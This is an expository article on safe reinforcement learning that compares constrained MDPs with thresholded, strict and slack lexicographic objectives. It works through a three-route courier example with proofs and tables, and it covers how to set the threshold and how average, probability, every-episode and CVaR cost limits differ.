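# Thresholded lexicographic objectives and constrained MDPs: when they agree, where they differ and how to set the threshold

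## What a cost budget and a thresholded priority each ask for

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The designer often cares about several quantities at once. A self-driving car, for example, should arrive soon, avoid collisions, obey traffic rules and keep its passengers comfortable. According to *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018), one reason to keep these quantities separate is that they are difficult to weigh in a single reward.

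When one of the quantities is safety, the designer usually wants it to come first, and there are two common ways to specify this. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximizes reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. A thresholded lexicographic objective ranks policies by safety up to a threshold, ignores any safety beyond it, and breaks ties by reward. ("Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters agree.) The two have the same solution whenever some policy can meet the budget, provided both apply to the same expected cost and the same set of policies. Most problems arise in designs where one of these conditions fails unnoticed.

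### States, policies and values

Both formulations build on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that makes decisions in sequence. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Each action brings a reward r and, in a safety problem, a cost c. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal one, although a run goes on forever if the task has no natural end. If the starting state varies, a start distribution gives the probability of each possible one.

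The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Total cost works the same way. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run has no end, but it also makes later harm count for less. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the total. A steady cost of x per step adds up to x/(1 − γ), so at the same γ a discounted budget of 4 allows a cost of 0.04 per step.

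A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a randomised policy picks by chance, with fixed probabilities, in at least one state. Because the environment may be random too, the same policy can produce very different episodes, so a policy is usually measured by its value, which is its expected return from the start. For a policy π, R(π) is the expected total reward and C(π) is the expected total cost.

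Some papers treat safety as a return to keep above a level, and others treat it as a cost to keep below one. Here we treat it as a cost C with a budget d. The safety return is then −C, so C ≤ d is the same condition as −C ≥ τ with τ = −d. For example, a budget of 4 is equivalent to a threshold of −4.

### A courier with three routes

A small example can separate most of the cases. In each episode, a courier chooses a route and makes one delivery. The reward is the fee, which is higher for faster delivery, and the cost measures damage done on the way. Discounting doesn't matter because each episode has only one decision.

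| Route | Reward | Cost in a single episode | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 1, always | 1 |
| Medium | 5 | 4, always | 4 |
| Fast | 10 | 50 in one episode in ten, otherwise 0 | 5 |

Every delivery on Slow or Medium does some damage, and the amount is predictable. On Fast, nine deliveries in ten do no damage and one in ten is disastrous. Fast's expected cost of 5 is only slightly above Medium's, but no single delivery on Fast costs 5.

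The courier may also randomise. A coin toss between Slow and Medium has an expected reward of 3.5 and an expected cost of 2.5, halfway between the two routes on both counts. In general a policy here is three probabilities, p(Slow), p(Medium) and p(Fast), which sum to one. Its two values are

R = 2 p(Slow) + 5 p(Medium) + 10 p(Fast)

C = 1 p(Slow) + 4 p(Medium) + 5 p(Fast).

### The budget

The CMDP problem is to maximise R(π) over all allowed policies subject to C(π) ≤ d. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, state it in essentially this form, with a discounted return, a discounted cost, a start distribution and a limit d. Their policies may randomise but depend only on the current state. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, also allows policies that use the whole history of the episode,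 and shows that using the history does not improve the best achievable result in the discounted problem.

Szepesvári also writes each constraint as a return that must reach a level, so the CMDP already contains the threshold τ under another name. The examples in that post are typical uses of a budget: a government that wants to slow the spread of a virus without wrecking the economy, or a robot that must maintain its success rate while running cheaply and smoothly. A CMDP can have any number of constraints, but the courier needs only one.

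In the courier's CMDP with d = 4, we choose the three probabilities to maximize 2 p(Slow) + 5 p(Medium) + 10 p(Fast), subject to p(Slow) + 4 p(Medium) + 5 p(Fast) ≤ 4.

A budget is feasible if at least one policy meets it. Cost no longer matters among the policies that do, and the definition doesn't rank the policies that exceed the budget.

### The thresholded priority

The thresholded lexicographic objective compares any two policies, inside the budget or not. First it clips the safety value at τ, which means replacing −C(π) by min(−C(π), τ). A policy π then ranks above π′ in either of two cases:

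- its clipped safety value is higher, so that min(−C(π), τ) > min(−C(π′), τ);
- the clipped safety values are equal and R(π) > R(π′).

Clipping treats every expected cost below d as equal to d, so cost affects the ranking only above d, where it takes priority over reward. At τ = −4 (d = 4), policies with expected costs of 2.5 and 4 both clip to −4, so they tie on safety and the one with more reward ranks higher. A policy with an expected cost of 4.1 ranks below both and above any policy at 4.2, regardless of reward.

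Tercan and Prabhu (2024) define the comparison for any number of objectives in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. The designer ranks the objectives by importance and sets a threshold for each except the last, because more of the last is always useful. With safety first and reward last, their definition reduces to the two cases above.

For d = 4, the courier's thresholded objective assigns each policy the pair (min(−C, −4), R) and selects the policy with the highest R among those with the highest first entry.

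### Strict and slack versions

Two variants of this ranking have nearly the same name, and a designer who uses an algorithm for one of them will get different behaviour. Tercan and Prabhu distinguish thresholds from slack with a remark about travel time, which extends easily to the third case. Suppose time has priority over the fare.

- Threshold: "I have to be there in 30 minutes."
- Slack: "I can be up to 20% slower than the fastest way there."
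- Strict: "I have to be there as soon as possible, and I'll compare fares only if two routes take exactly as long."

The strict lexicographic objective is the same ranking without the clipping, so it puts minimising cost first and then maximising reward among the policies that tie. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) derive a version of it from an axiom they call Safety First, under which some outcome is so bad that a gamble with any chance of it is worse than every gamble without it. They also compare the strict ranking with a constraint, using the example of an agent that wants a short path to a target with an unsafe region in the way. Under the strict ranking, the agent goes all the way round the region. Under a constraint that allows some positive share of the path to be unsafe, it can cut through the corner. If the constraint allows none, the agent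 goes round as well, so the two approaches coincide when the limit is the lowest attainable risk.

Under a strict ranking, the courier would have to prefer a cost of 1 to a cost of 1.01, however much reward that gave up. This is a demanding requirement. Shakerinava and colleagues restrict lexicographic objectives to settings where the designer will not trade one objective for another, and they grant that such settings may be less common in practice. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) identified a further practical problem early on, which is that a second criterion is useful only if the first leaves several policies tied. Expected costs are real numbers, so they seldom tie by chance. The main reason for having a threshold is to create such ties by clipping.

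Slack also produces ties, but it is measured from the best attainable value instead of from zero. Let m be the lowest expected cost that any allowed policy can reach from the start. A slack of δ then admits every policy with C(π) ≤ m + δ. In the courier's town m = 1, so a slack of 3 admits the same policies as a budget of 4. If roadworks raise only the cost of Slow, to 3, then m rises to 3 and the slack limit rises to 6, which admits even Fast, while an absolute budget stays at 4. A slack limit therefore loosens as the world gets more dangerous. That may be reasonable when the cost is travel time, but when the cost is damage, the designer ought to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

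Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) introduced slack into this literature in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, using the example of a semi-autonomous car whose driver cares about travel time and the effort of driving manually. Li and Czarnecki moved from an absolute threshold to slack because the values a neural network learns are often inaccurate, which makes a fixed threshold on them unreliable. Their slack applies to each decision and is measured from the best action available there, so the losses it permits can accumulate. By their bound, a slack of 0.1 per decision at γ = 0.99 can add up to a loss of almost 10, measured from the start, which is two and a half times the courier's whole budget.

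Papers use the name "lexicographic MDP" for different problems. Tercan and Prabhu use it for the thresholded problem, Wray and colleagues for the one with slack, and Shakerinava and colleagues for the strict one. Li and Czarnecki use the letter τ for both the threshold and the slack. Readers can tell the problems apart by how a paper compares values. The thresholded problem clips them at a fixed number, the one with slack subtracts the slack from a maximum, and the strict one does neither.

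### Where the two came from

The cost budget comes from operations research. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, showed how to write finite-horizon Markov decision problems as linear programs, which can include many side constraints that the usual dynamic programming methods handle badly. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, maximised the long-run average reward under a hard limit on the long-run average cost. They had in mind computers and communication networks, where the limit might apply to how often the system crashes. They used averages because such systems perform so many operations in a short time that discounting hardly matters. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* brought this work together, and Rao and colleagues still cited it in 2026 for the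 definition of a constrained MDP.

Ranked criteria are about as old. Gábor and colleagues credit Mitten (1964) and Sobel (1975) with the early work on ordered criteria in sequential decisions, and Li and Czarnecki trace the thresholded ordering back to Waltz's "hierarchical optimization criteria". Gábor and colleagues brought this ordering into reinforcement learning. Their example is Leibniz's ass, a hungry animal halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the other, and since it cannot bear to lose either, it stays put and starves. They model this as an MDP with twelve states (three positions for the ass, and each plate full or empty) and three actions, and propose a compromise in which the ass loses as few plates as possible while eating enough to stay alive. To implement this, they cap the value of food at the amount needed to survive, so that all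 policies that keep the ass alive tie, and then prefer those with fewer stolen plates.

The compromise is a constrained problem and the ranking is a translation of it, so the 1998 paper already contained both formulations. The paper was revised in 2004 after a reader found a fault in the step from the constrained problem to the ranked one. The revised version clips the food value repeatedly, inside the recursion that computes it, and comes with a warning that this can lose optimal solutions of the original problem. Thresholded Q-learning, the family of learning algorithms that developed from the paper, similarly clips in each state, whereas the definition above clips once, at the start.

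### The decisions in order

Writing "safety first, limit 4" leaves most of the specification open. The decisions below are best made in this order, with the number set late, because there is little point in tuning a limit before knowing what it applies to. A limit of 4 on the average delivery, for example, is different from a limit of 4 on every delivery.

1. Does the limit apply to the average cost or to the cost of each episode? Both of the courier's specifications use the expected cost, in which Fast's one disaster in ten appears as a 5.
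2. Does it apply only from the start, or again from every state the agent reaches? The courier decides once and never meets this question. A courier who chooses a second road after a costly first one does.
3. May the agent randomise, or must it do the same thing each time it is in the same state?
4. What should the agent do if no policy meets the limit? At d = 0.5 all three routes are too costly. The courier's CMDP then has no solution, while the thresholded ranking still puts one policy on top.
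5. What is the number, and is it an absolute level or a slack from the best attainable?
6. Which measurements on the trained agent would show that it meets the limit as the designer has now defined it?

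## When the two formulations have the same solution

The thresholded objective works in two stages. The safety stage keeps every policy with the highest clipped safety value, and the reward stage picks the one with the most reward among those. The objective therefore agrees with the CMDP if the safety stage keeps exactly the policies that meet the budget.

### The proof

Written in terms of cost, the clipped safety value is

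min(−C(π), −d) = −max(C(π), d)

So the safety stage minimises max(C(π), d). What it keeps depends on whether the budget is feasible.

If some policy meets the budget, the minimum of max(C(π), d) over policies is d, and a policy reaches it if and only if C(π) ≤ d. The reward stage then maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, which is the CMDP.

Suppose no policy meets the budget. Every C(π) is then above d, so clipping changes nothing and the safety stage minimises cost. It keeps the policies with C(π) = m, where m is the minimum attainable cost. Because no policy has a cost below m, this condition is the same as C(π) ≤ m, so the reward stage is a CMDP with budget m.

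The budget is feasible when m ≤ d and infeasible when m > d, so in both cases the right budget is the larger of the two numbers. A thresholded objective with threshold −d has the same solutions as a CMDP with budget

b = max(d, m).

This argument works for any set of policies that each have a cost and a reward, not just those of a Markov decision process, as long as some policy attains the minimum cost. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, some policy always does.

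In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) study tasks that run undiscounted until the agent reaches a goal, using the slack version of the ranking. They prove that, under two assumptions, an optimal policy exists and is certain to reach the goal. The first is that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal. The second is that every policy that might fail to reach it has infinite cost on the top-priority objective. A safety cost easily breaks the second assumption, because a courier who never leaves the depot does no damage. If staying there is an allowed policy, then m = 0 and a strict ranking may well keep the courier at the depot.

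### The courier at two budgets

The courier's problem is small enough to solve by hand. Comparing the two formulas for R and C shows that, for every policy,

R = 2C − 3 p(Medium).

Reward is therefore at most twice the cost, and it reaches that level only if the courier never takes Medium. For a budget between 1 and 5, the best policy mixes Slow and Fast so that the expected cost is exactly d, and earns 2d. Such a mixture costs 1 + 4 p(Fast), which gives p(Fast) = (d − 1)/4. At d = 4 the courier takes Fast with probability 3/4 and earns 8. At d = 3 the probability is 1/2 and the reward is 6. (A later section explains why the best policy randomises.)

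The thresholded objective should give the same answers. The table shows the pair it assigns to each of five policies, with the clipped safety value first and the reward second.

| Policy | C | R | Pair at d = 4 | Pair at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 2 | (−4, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| 1/2 Slow, 1/2 Fast | 3 | 6 | (−4, 6) | (−3, 6) |
| Medium | 4 | 5 | (−4, 5) | (−4, 5) |
| 1/4 Slow, 3/4 Fast | 4 | 8 | (−4, 8) | (−4, 8) |
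| Fast | 5 | 10 | (−5, 10) | (−5, 10) |

At d = 4, the first four policies tie for first on safety, and the mixture with 3/4 Fast has the highest reward of these. At d = 3, only Slow and the even mixture tie for first on safety, and the even mixture has the higher reward, 6.

The equivalence applies only to the best policies. At d = 3, for example, the thresholded objective ranks Medium above Fast, while the CMDP ranks neither.

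### What has to match

The proof assumes that both formulations use the same C, the same R and the same set of policies, and that each is solved to its true optimum. These are four conditions to check before using an algorithm for one formulation to solve the other.

- The start distribution must be the same. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from a CMDP that averages over possible starting states, but solves it with a thresholded comparison that checks the constraints at each of those states separately. The paper itself calls this conservative. If two starts are equally likely and a policy costs 2 from one and 6 from the other, it meets a budget of 4 on average but fails the separate check.
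- The policy class must be the same. The same paper considers only deterministic policies. A deterministic courier with d = 4 has to take Medium and earns 5, where a randomising courier earns 8. The two formulations still agree if both are deterministic, or if both may randomise.
- The statistic of cost must be the same. The proof takes the expected cost first and clips afterwards. An algorithm that clips the cost of each episode and then averages would give Fast a cost of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 50 = 8.6 at d = 4, and the courier would end up on Medium. That amounts to a limit on every episode, which the next section takes up.
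- The optimisation must be exact. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that keeps, at each decision, all actions within a small tolerance of the best. The losses can accumulate as they do with Li and Czarnecki's slack, so a designer who asked for the minimum cost m may get a policy that costs more.

The policy class also affects m. Restricting the agent to deterministic policies does not raise m, because one of them always attains the lowest expected cost, but other restrictions can. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on a fixed set of recorded data and requires the new policy to stay close to the one that produced the data. The relevant m is then the lowest expected cost among those nearby policies, so a budget that is feasible in the real environment may be infeasible for an agent trained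 this way.

### An equivalent budget for each variant

The strict and slack versions also reduce to a CMDP. Neither uses clipping, so their budgets follow directly from their definitions. The budget is m for the strict ranking and m + δ for a slack of δ.

The table compares the variants on a usual day (m = 1), during the roadworks on Slow (m = 3) and on ice, which adds 5 to the cost of every route (m = 6). Each cell gives the equivalent budget and the best reward within that budget.

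| Objective | Equivalent budget | Usual day | Roadworks | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | m | 1, earns 2 | 3, earns 2 | 6, earns 2 |
| Slack, δ = 3 | m + δ | 4, earns 8 | 6, earns 10 | 9, earns 8 |
| Threshold, d = 4 | max(d, m) | 4, earns 8 | 4, earns 6 | 6, earns 2 |
| CMDP, d = 4 | d, if m ≤ d | 4, earns 8 | 4, earns 6 | no solution |

On a usual day the slack, the threshold and the CMDP all give the same policy, so a designer who tests only on usual days can't tell them apart. On ice, where no policy can meet a budget of 4, the thresholded objective gives the same result as the strict ranking.

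The proof above is consistent with the claim by Skalse and colleagues that lexicographic optimisation of two rewards is "qualitatively different" from maximising one reward under a constraint on the other, and that the resulting policies will in general differ. Their claim is about the strict version, in which the agent maximises the first reward outright and considers the second only among the policies that do so. In terms of these budgets, they are comparing a budget of m with a budget of d, which give different policies whenever d is above m and the extra budget allows more reward. On a usual day, the courier earns 2 with a budget of m and 8 with a budget of d.

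They prefer the strict version for safety because the designer doesn't need to know in advance how much safety is attainable. This is an advantage over a plain CMDP, which has no solution if the designer guesses a d below m. The advantage is smaller compared with the thresholded objective, which also has a solution for any d, although the designer still has to choose d.

The strict version can also be solved as a constrained problem. In a second family of algorithms, Skalse and colleagues first optimise the top objective, then optimise the next one subject to a constraint set by the value the first has reached. They handle the constraint by Lagrangian relaxation, which penalises each unit of violation and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. The standard guarantee for this technique requires some policy to lie strictly inside the limit. No policy does so when the budget is m,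 so they loosen the constraint by a small tolerance that shrinks during training. A threshold above m already leaves this room, which makes the thresholded problem easier to solve in this respect.

In *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, Li and Sun (2017) also write the strict problem as a sequence of CMDPs, each optimising the next objective while holding all earlier ones at their best values. They note that this is inefficient because solving each CMDP means searching the whole set of policies again. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they instead propose working backwards from the last step and discarding, in each state, the actions that are not optimal for a higher objective. This works for the strict ranking because a policy with no slack in its budget has to act optimally in every state it reaches. With a budget above m, the agent can use the slack in different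 states, and filtering each state separately cannot determine how to allocate it.

### Several costs in order of priority

Designers often have more than one safety requirement, and these can conflict. *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has the right of way but must wait because another driver has failed to yield.

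Suppose there are k costs C₁, …, C_k in order of importance, with budgets d₁, …, d_k, and reward comes last. The single-cost argument applies to each cost in turn. Let Π₀ be the set of all allowed policies. Then, for i = 1, …, k:

1. find m_i, the lowest value of C_i among the policies in Π_{i−1};
2. set b_i = max(d_i, m_i);
3. let Π_i be the policies in Π_{i−1} with C_i(π) ≤ b_i.

The final step is to maximise R over Π_k. The earlier proof applies to each step, with Π_{i−1} in place of the full set of policies. The result is a single CMDP with budgets b₁, …, b_k. Only m₁ depends on the task alone, because each later m_i also depends on the budgets b₁, …, b_{i−1}.

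If some policy π* meets all the budgets, their order makes no difference. Since π* is in Π₀, m₁ ≤ C₁(π*) ≤ d₁, so b₁ = d₁ and π* is also in Π₁. By the same reasoning, π* is in every later set and each b_i equals d_i. The final set therefore contains the policies that meet all k budgets.

The order of the budgets can change the answer when no policy meets them all. Suppose the courier's town also limits noise. Slow and Fast both run past houses and have a noise cost of 4, while Medium runs past fields and has a noise cost of 1, so the expected noise is 4 − 3 p(Medium). With a damage budget of 4 and a noise budget of 3, the courier can meet both. Under either order, the best policy takes Slow with probability 1/6, Medium with probability 1/3 and Fast with probability 1/2, and earns 7.

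If we lower both budgets to 2, a policy can meet either one but not both. Keeping noise within 2 requires choosing Medium at least two-thirds of the time, while keeping damage within 2 requires choosing it at most one-third of the time.

| Treatment | Slow | Medium | Fast | Damage | Noise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage first, then noise | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Noise first, then damage | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
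| Damage only, noise dropped | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The cost that comes first meets its budget, and the other is as low as the remaining policies allow. In both orders, only one policy is left when reward is considered. The last row is for comparison with an algorithm discussed below.

*Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (Wray, 2019) describes the same contrast with graphs in which each objective is a node and an arrow from one objective to another means that the first constrains the second. A lexicographic problem is a chain, in which each limit depends on the best value attainable under the objectives above it. A CMDP is a fan, in which every constraint points directly at the reward and has a fixed constant as its limit. For the courier with two budgets of 2, the CMDP has no solution because the designer set the two limits independently and no policy meets both, whereas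 the lexicographic problem has a solution for either order because it works out the second limit after applying the first.

### Solving one problem through the other

The recursion is close to an existing algorithm for the slack version. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein proposed it in 2015, and Miura and colleagues restate it under the name CM-Map. It takes a list of costs in order of importance, including the performance objective written as a cost, and a slack δ_i for each cost except the last. It begins with an empty list of limits and goes through the costs in order:

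1. minimise the expected value of cost i from the start, subject to the limits found so far;
2. add a new limit for cost i, equal to the minimum just found plus δ_i.

The policy from the last round is the solution. Miura and colleagues give a minimal example with two paths to a goal. The upper path has costs (0, 1) and the lower path has costs (1, 0). The first cost has priority, and its slack is 0.3. The first round finds that the minimum first cost is 0, so the limit on that cost is 0.3. The second round minimises the second cost within that limit by taking the lower path with probability 0.3, which reduces the second cost from 1 to 0.7.

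Each round of the original version is a linear program whose variables are the policy's occupancy measure, the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Expected cost is linear in these variables, so each new limit adds one linear constraint. But the program covers every state in the problem, so Miura and colleagues replace it with a heuristic search that expands only the states that look relevant. They reuse the estimates from the first round to guide later rounds.

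Only the second step has to change for thresholds. The new limit becomes max(d_i, m_i), where m_i is the minimum just found, and CM-Map then carries out the recursion above. Every round is feasible because no limit is below the minimum the remaining policies can reach. Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage of the slack version over constrained problems, which can have no solution when a limit is too tight. The thresholded version has the same advantage.

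A designer who translates a constrained problem into a ranked one must also keep the priorities in the right order. One of the test problems in the same paper began as a constrained search-and-rescue task, in which the goal was to minimise rescue time while using at most half the fuel that the vehicle would burn if time were the only objective. Miura and colleagues recast it with time as the first objective and fuel as the second. The new version is a reasonable test for their algorithm, but it is a different problem, in which the goal is to use the least fuel within an allowance of time. A translation with the same solution would put fuel first, with a threshold at the original limit, because the constrained quantity always takes priority.

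Tercan and Prabhu suggest another reduction. When all constraints can hold together, the order of the objectives is irrelevant and a single CMDP is enough. Otherwise, they say, the main task is to find the largest k such that the k most important objectives can all meet their thresholds. The simplest method adds one constraint at a time until the problem becomes infeasible, so the number of CMDPs to solve grows linearly with the number of objectives. A binary search could be faster.

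However, finding k is not enough to solve the ranked problem. If the courier has a damage budget of 0.5, which no route can meet, the search returns k = 0 and keeps no constraints. If the designer then maximises reward under the remaining constraints, the courier takes Fast every time, which has the highest expected damage of any policy. Under the thresholded ranking, it takes Slow. A similar problem arises when the damage and noise budgets are both 2, because the search keeps the damage constraint and drops the noise one. The courier then follows the policy in the last row of the earlier table, with a noise of 4, whereas the ranking would reduce noise to 3. Failing to meet one threshold also doesn't determine the outcome for lower-ranked objectives, since the remaining policies may still be able to meet their thresholds.

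Tercan and Prabhu's definition of the ranking covers these cases, so the gap is only in the reduction. Replacing each feasibility test with a minimisation closes it. The minimum shows whether the threshold can be met and, if it can't, gives the limit to use instead. The resulting procedure, the modified CM-Map, needs one optimisation per objective, so it is no slower than adding the constraints one at a time. Binary search can still find k faster, but every cost after the first failure needs its own minimisation.

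Citing the 2015 paper, Yang and colleagues describe the relation in the opposite direction, writing that solving a CMDP is equivalent to solving a sequence of lexicographic MDPs. Miura and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2015 paper, present its algorithm as turning one lexicographic problem into a series of constrained ones, and the recursion supports their reading. A CMDP with a feasible budget has the same solution as a single thresholded problem, so no sequence is needed. It also has the same solution as a single slack problem with δ = d − m, but finding δ requires computing m first.

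*LexiSafe* defines a safety objective, which minimises cost, and a performance objective, which maximises reward over all policies whose expected cost is within a fixed budget. The performance objective does not depend on the result of the safety objective, so it is the CMDP itself, with the added requirement to stay close to the recorded data. If no policy can meet the budget, the performance objective has no solution, because the definition does not fall back to m. The safety phase helps training by moving the neural network towards low-cost behaviour. The reward phase then adjusts the same network while a Lagrange multiplier penalises cost over the budget.

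The version for several costs also uses fixed budgets, so the order of the costs should not affect which policy is best if some policy can meet every budget. Yang and colleagues trained agents in a driving simulator with the crash cost ahead of the speed cost, and then with the order reversed. In both cases, the cost with priority fell first, and the agent then increased its reward while keeping both costs within budget.

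## Choosing between a limit on the average and a limit on every episode

With a budget of 4, the courier's best policy in the CMDP takes Slow a quarter of the time and Fast otherwise. Its expected cost is exactly 4, but 67.5% of deliveries cost nothing, 25% cost 1 and 7.5% cost 50. This policy suits a designer who wants to limit the yearly repair bill, but about one delivery in thirteen would break a limit of 4 on the damage from each delivery. Both the CMDP and the thresholded objective can express either limit, so choosing between the two formulations does not determine which limit applies.

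### Four limits and a fifth option

Let Z be the total cost of one episode, which varies between episodes and has expectation C(π). Let Z_t be the cost of the same episode up to and including step t. The designer can then set any of the following limits. The names in brackets are the usual ones, as in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025).

- **Average** (expectation constraint): E[Z] ≤ d.
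- **Probability** (chance constraint): P(Z > d) ≤ ε, where the designer also chooses ε, for example 5%.
- **Every episode** (almost-sure constraint): P(Z ≤ d) = 1.
- **Every moment** (anytime constraint): P(Z_t ≤ d for every t) = 1.

A policy that meets the every-moment limit also meets the every-episode limit, and therefore the other two. If costs are never negative, the running cost never falls, so an episode that ends within budget was within budget throughout, and the every-episode and every-moment limits are equivalent. They differ when the agent can regain budget. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a car whose cost is fuel, whose budget is the size of the tank, and which earns negative costs at refuelling stations. If the tank holds 40 litres, a trip that burns 50 litres and then takes on 30 has a total cost of 20, which is within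 budget, but the car runs out of fuel before it reaches the station.

The average and probability limits do not imply each other. The courier's policy above meets the average limit but exceeds the budget in 7.5% of deliveries, so it fails a 5% limit. When costs are non-negative, the expected cost gives a weak bound on the share of episodes over d, which by Markov's inequality is at most E[Z]/d. To guarantee 5% this way at d = 4, the courier would need an expected cost of at most 0.2, but every route costs at least 1.

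Another option is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that costs 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within their budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes average 100. At α = 1 the CVaR is the mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. If a policy's CVaR is at most d, so is its mean cost. Its cost also exceeds d in at most a fraction α of episodes, because otherwise every episode in the worst fraction α would cost more than d, and so would their average.

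A safety guarantee that holds with high probability may still limit only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability over the randomness of learning and model sampling, every policy the agent executes has an *expected* cost within budget. This does not bound how many episodes exceed the budget.

### The courier's best policy under each limit

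Only Fast can exceed a budget of 4, and it does so in one delivery in ten, so the share of deliveries over budget is p(Fast)/10. An every-episode limit rules out Fast, and the better of the remaining routes is Medium, which earns 5. If up to 5% of deliveries may go over budget, the courier can take Fast half the time and Medium the other half, earning 7.5 on average. The expected cost of that policy is 4.5, so it would violate the average limit.

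| Limit, at d = 4 | Best policy | Reward | Average cost | Over budget | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/4 Slow, 3/4 Fast | 8 | 4 | 7.5% | 37.75 |
| Probability, ε = 5% | 1/2 Medium, 1/2 Fast | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5% | 27 |
| Average and probability together | 1/6 Slow, 1/3 Medium, 1/2 Fast | 7 | 4 | 5% | 27 |
| CVaR of the worst tenth | Medium | 5 | 4 | 0% | 4 |
| Every episode | Medium | 5 | 4 | 0% | 4 |

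For this courier, tightening the average budget is a poor substitute for limiting every delivery. With any average budget between 1 and 4, the best policy still takes Fast some of the time. At exactly 1, it takes only Slow and earns 2, although Medium would meet the every-episode limit and earn 5. McMahan and Zhu prove more generally that a policy that is optimal under an average or probability limit can violate an anytime limit by any amount. They also prove that reducing the budget until the policy complies can leave it arbitrarily far from the best.

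The reward also changes differently with the budget. Under the average limit the courier's reward is 2d, so lowering d from 4 to 3.9 reduces it by 0.2. Under the every-episode limit the same change rules out Medium and cuts the reward from 5 to 2. McMahan and Zhu show that the best value under an anytime limit is a discontinuous function of both the budget and the costs. A small error in measuring Medium's damage could have the same effect as lowering d, so an accurate cost model matters more under an every-episode limit than under an average one.

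### Clipping before or after the expectation

The thresholded objective involves two operations on cost, clipping and taking an expectation, and their order decides which limit it expresses.

The usual definition takes the expectation first and then clips:

min(−E[Z], −d)

Applying the threshold to the expected return limits the average, and gives the same solution as the CMDP whenever the budget is feasible. Tercan and Prabhu define their comparison on expected returns, and the learning algorithms do the same. *gTLO* (2022) describes these algorithms as learning Q-values, which estimate the expected return after each action, and comparing actions by min(Q, threshold). *gTLO* notes in a footnote that some cases call for the opposite order, with the threshold applied to each episode's return before taking the expectation. A designer who uses one of these algorithms unmodified gets a limit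 on expected cost, even if they meant to limit the cost of every episode.

Clipping the cost of each episode first gives

E[min(−Z, −d)] = −d − E[max(Z − d, 0)]

The last term is the expected excess, the average amount by which episodes go over budget, counting zero for those that stay within it. It is never negative, so the objective is at most −d, and a policy reaches −d only if its episodes stay within budget with probability 1. When some policy can do that, the safety stage keeps exactly the policies that meet the every-episode limit, and the reward stage picks the one with the highest reward. For the courier, every mixture of Slow and Medium scores −4, while the policy chosen by the CMDP scores −7.45. The reward stage then picks Medium, which has the highest reward of the policies that score −4.

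A probability limit needs a different first objective, the probability of staying within budget, with its own threshold:

min(P(Z ≤ d), 1 − ε)

Here the designer sets a budget d, above which an episode counts as a failure, and a required probability of success, 1 − ε. The probability of failure is the expected value of a cost that is 1 when an episode exceeds d and 0 otherwise, so this is a limit of ε on the average of that cost. The equivalence with the CMDP therefore still holds.

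| Limit | First objective | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −E[Z] | −d |
| Probability | P(Z ≤ d) | 1 − ε |
| Every episode | E[min(−Z, −d)] | −d, its ceiling |
| Every moment | E[min(−Z_max, −d)], where Z_max is the highest running cost | −d, its ceiling |
| CVaR | −CVaR(Z) | −d |

Setting ε = 0 in the second row also gives the every-episode limit. This probability version and the clipped version agree as long as some policy can meet the limit. If none can, the probability version minimises how often the agent goes over budget, and the clipped version minimises the expected excess.

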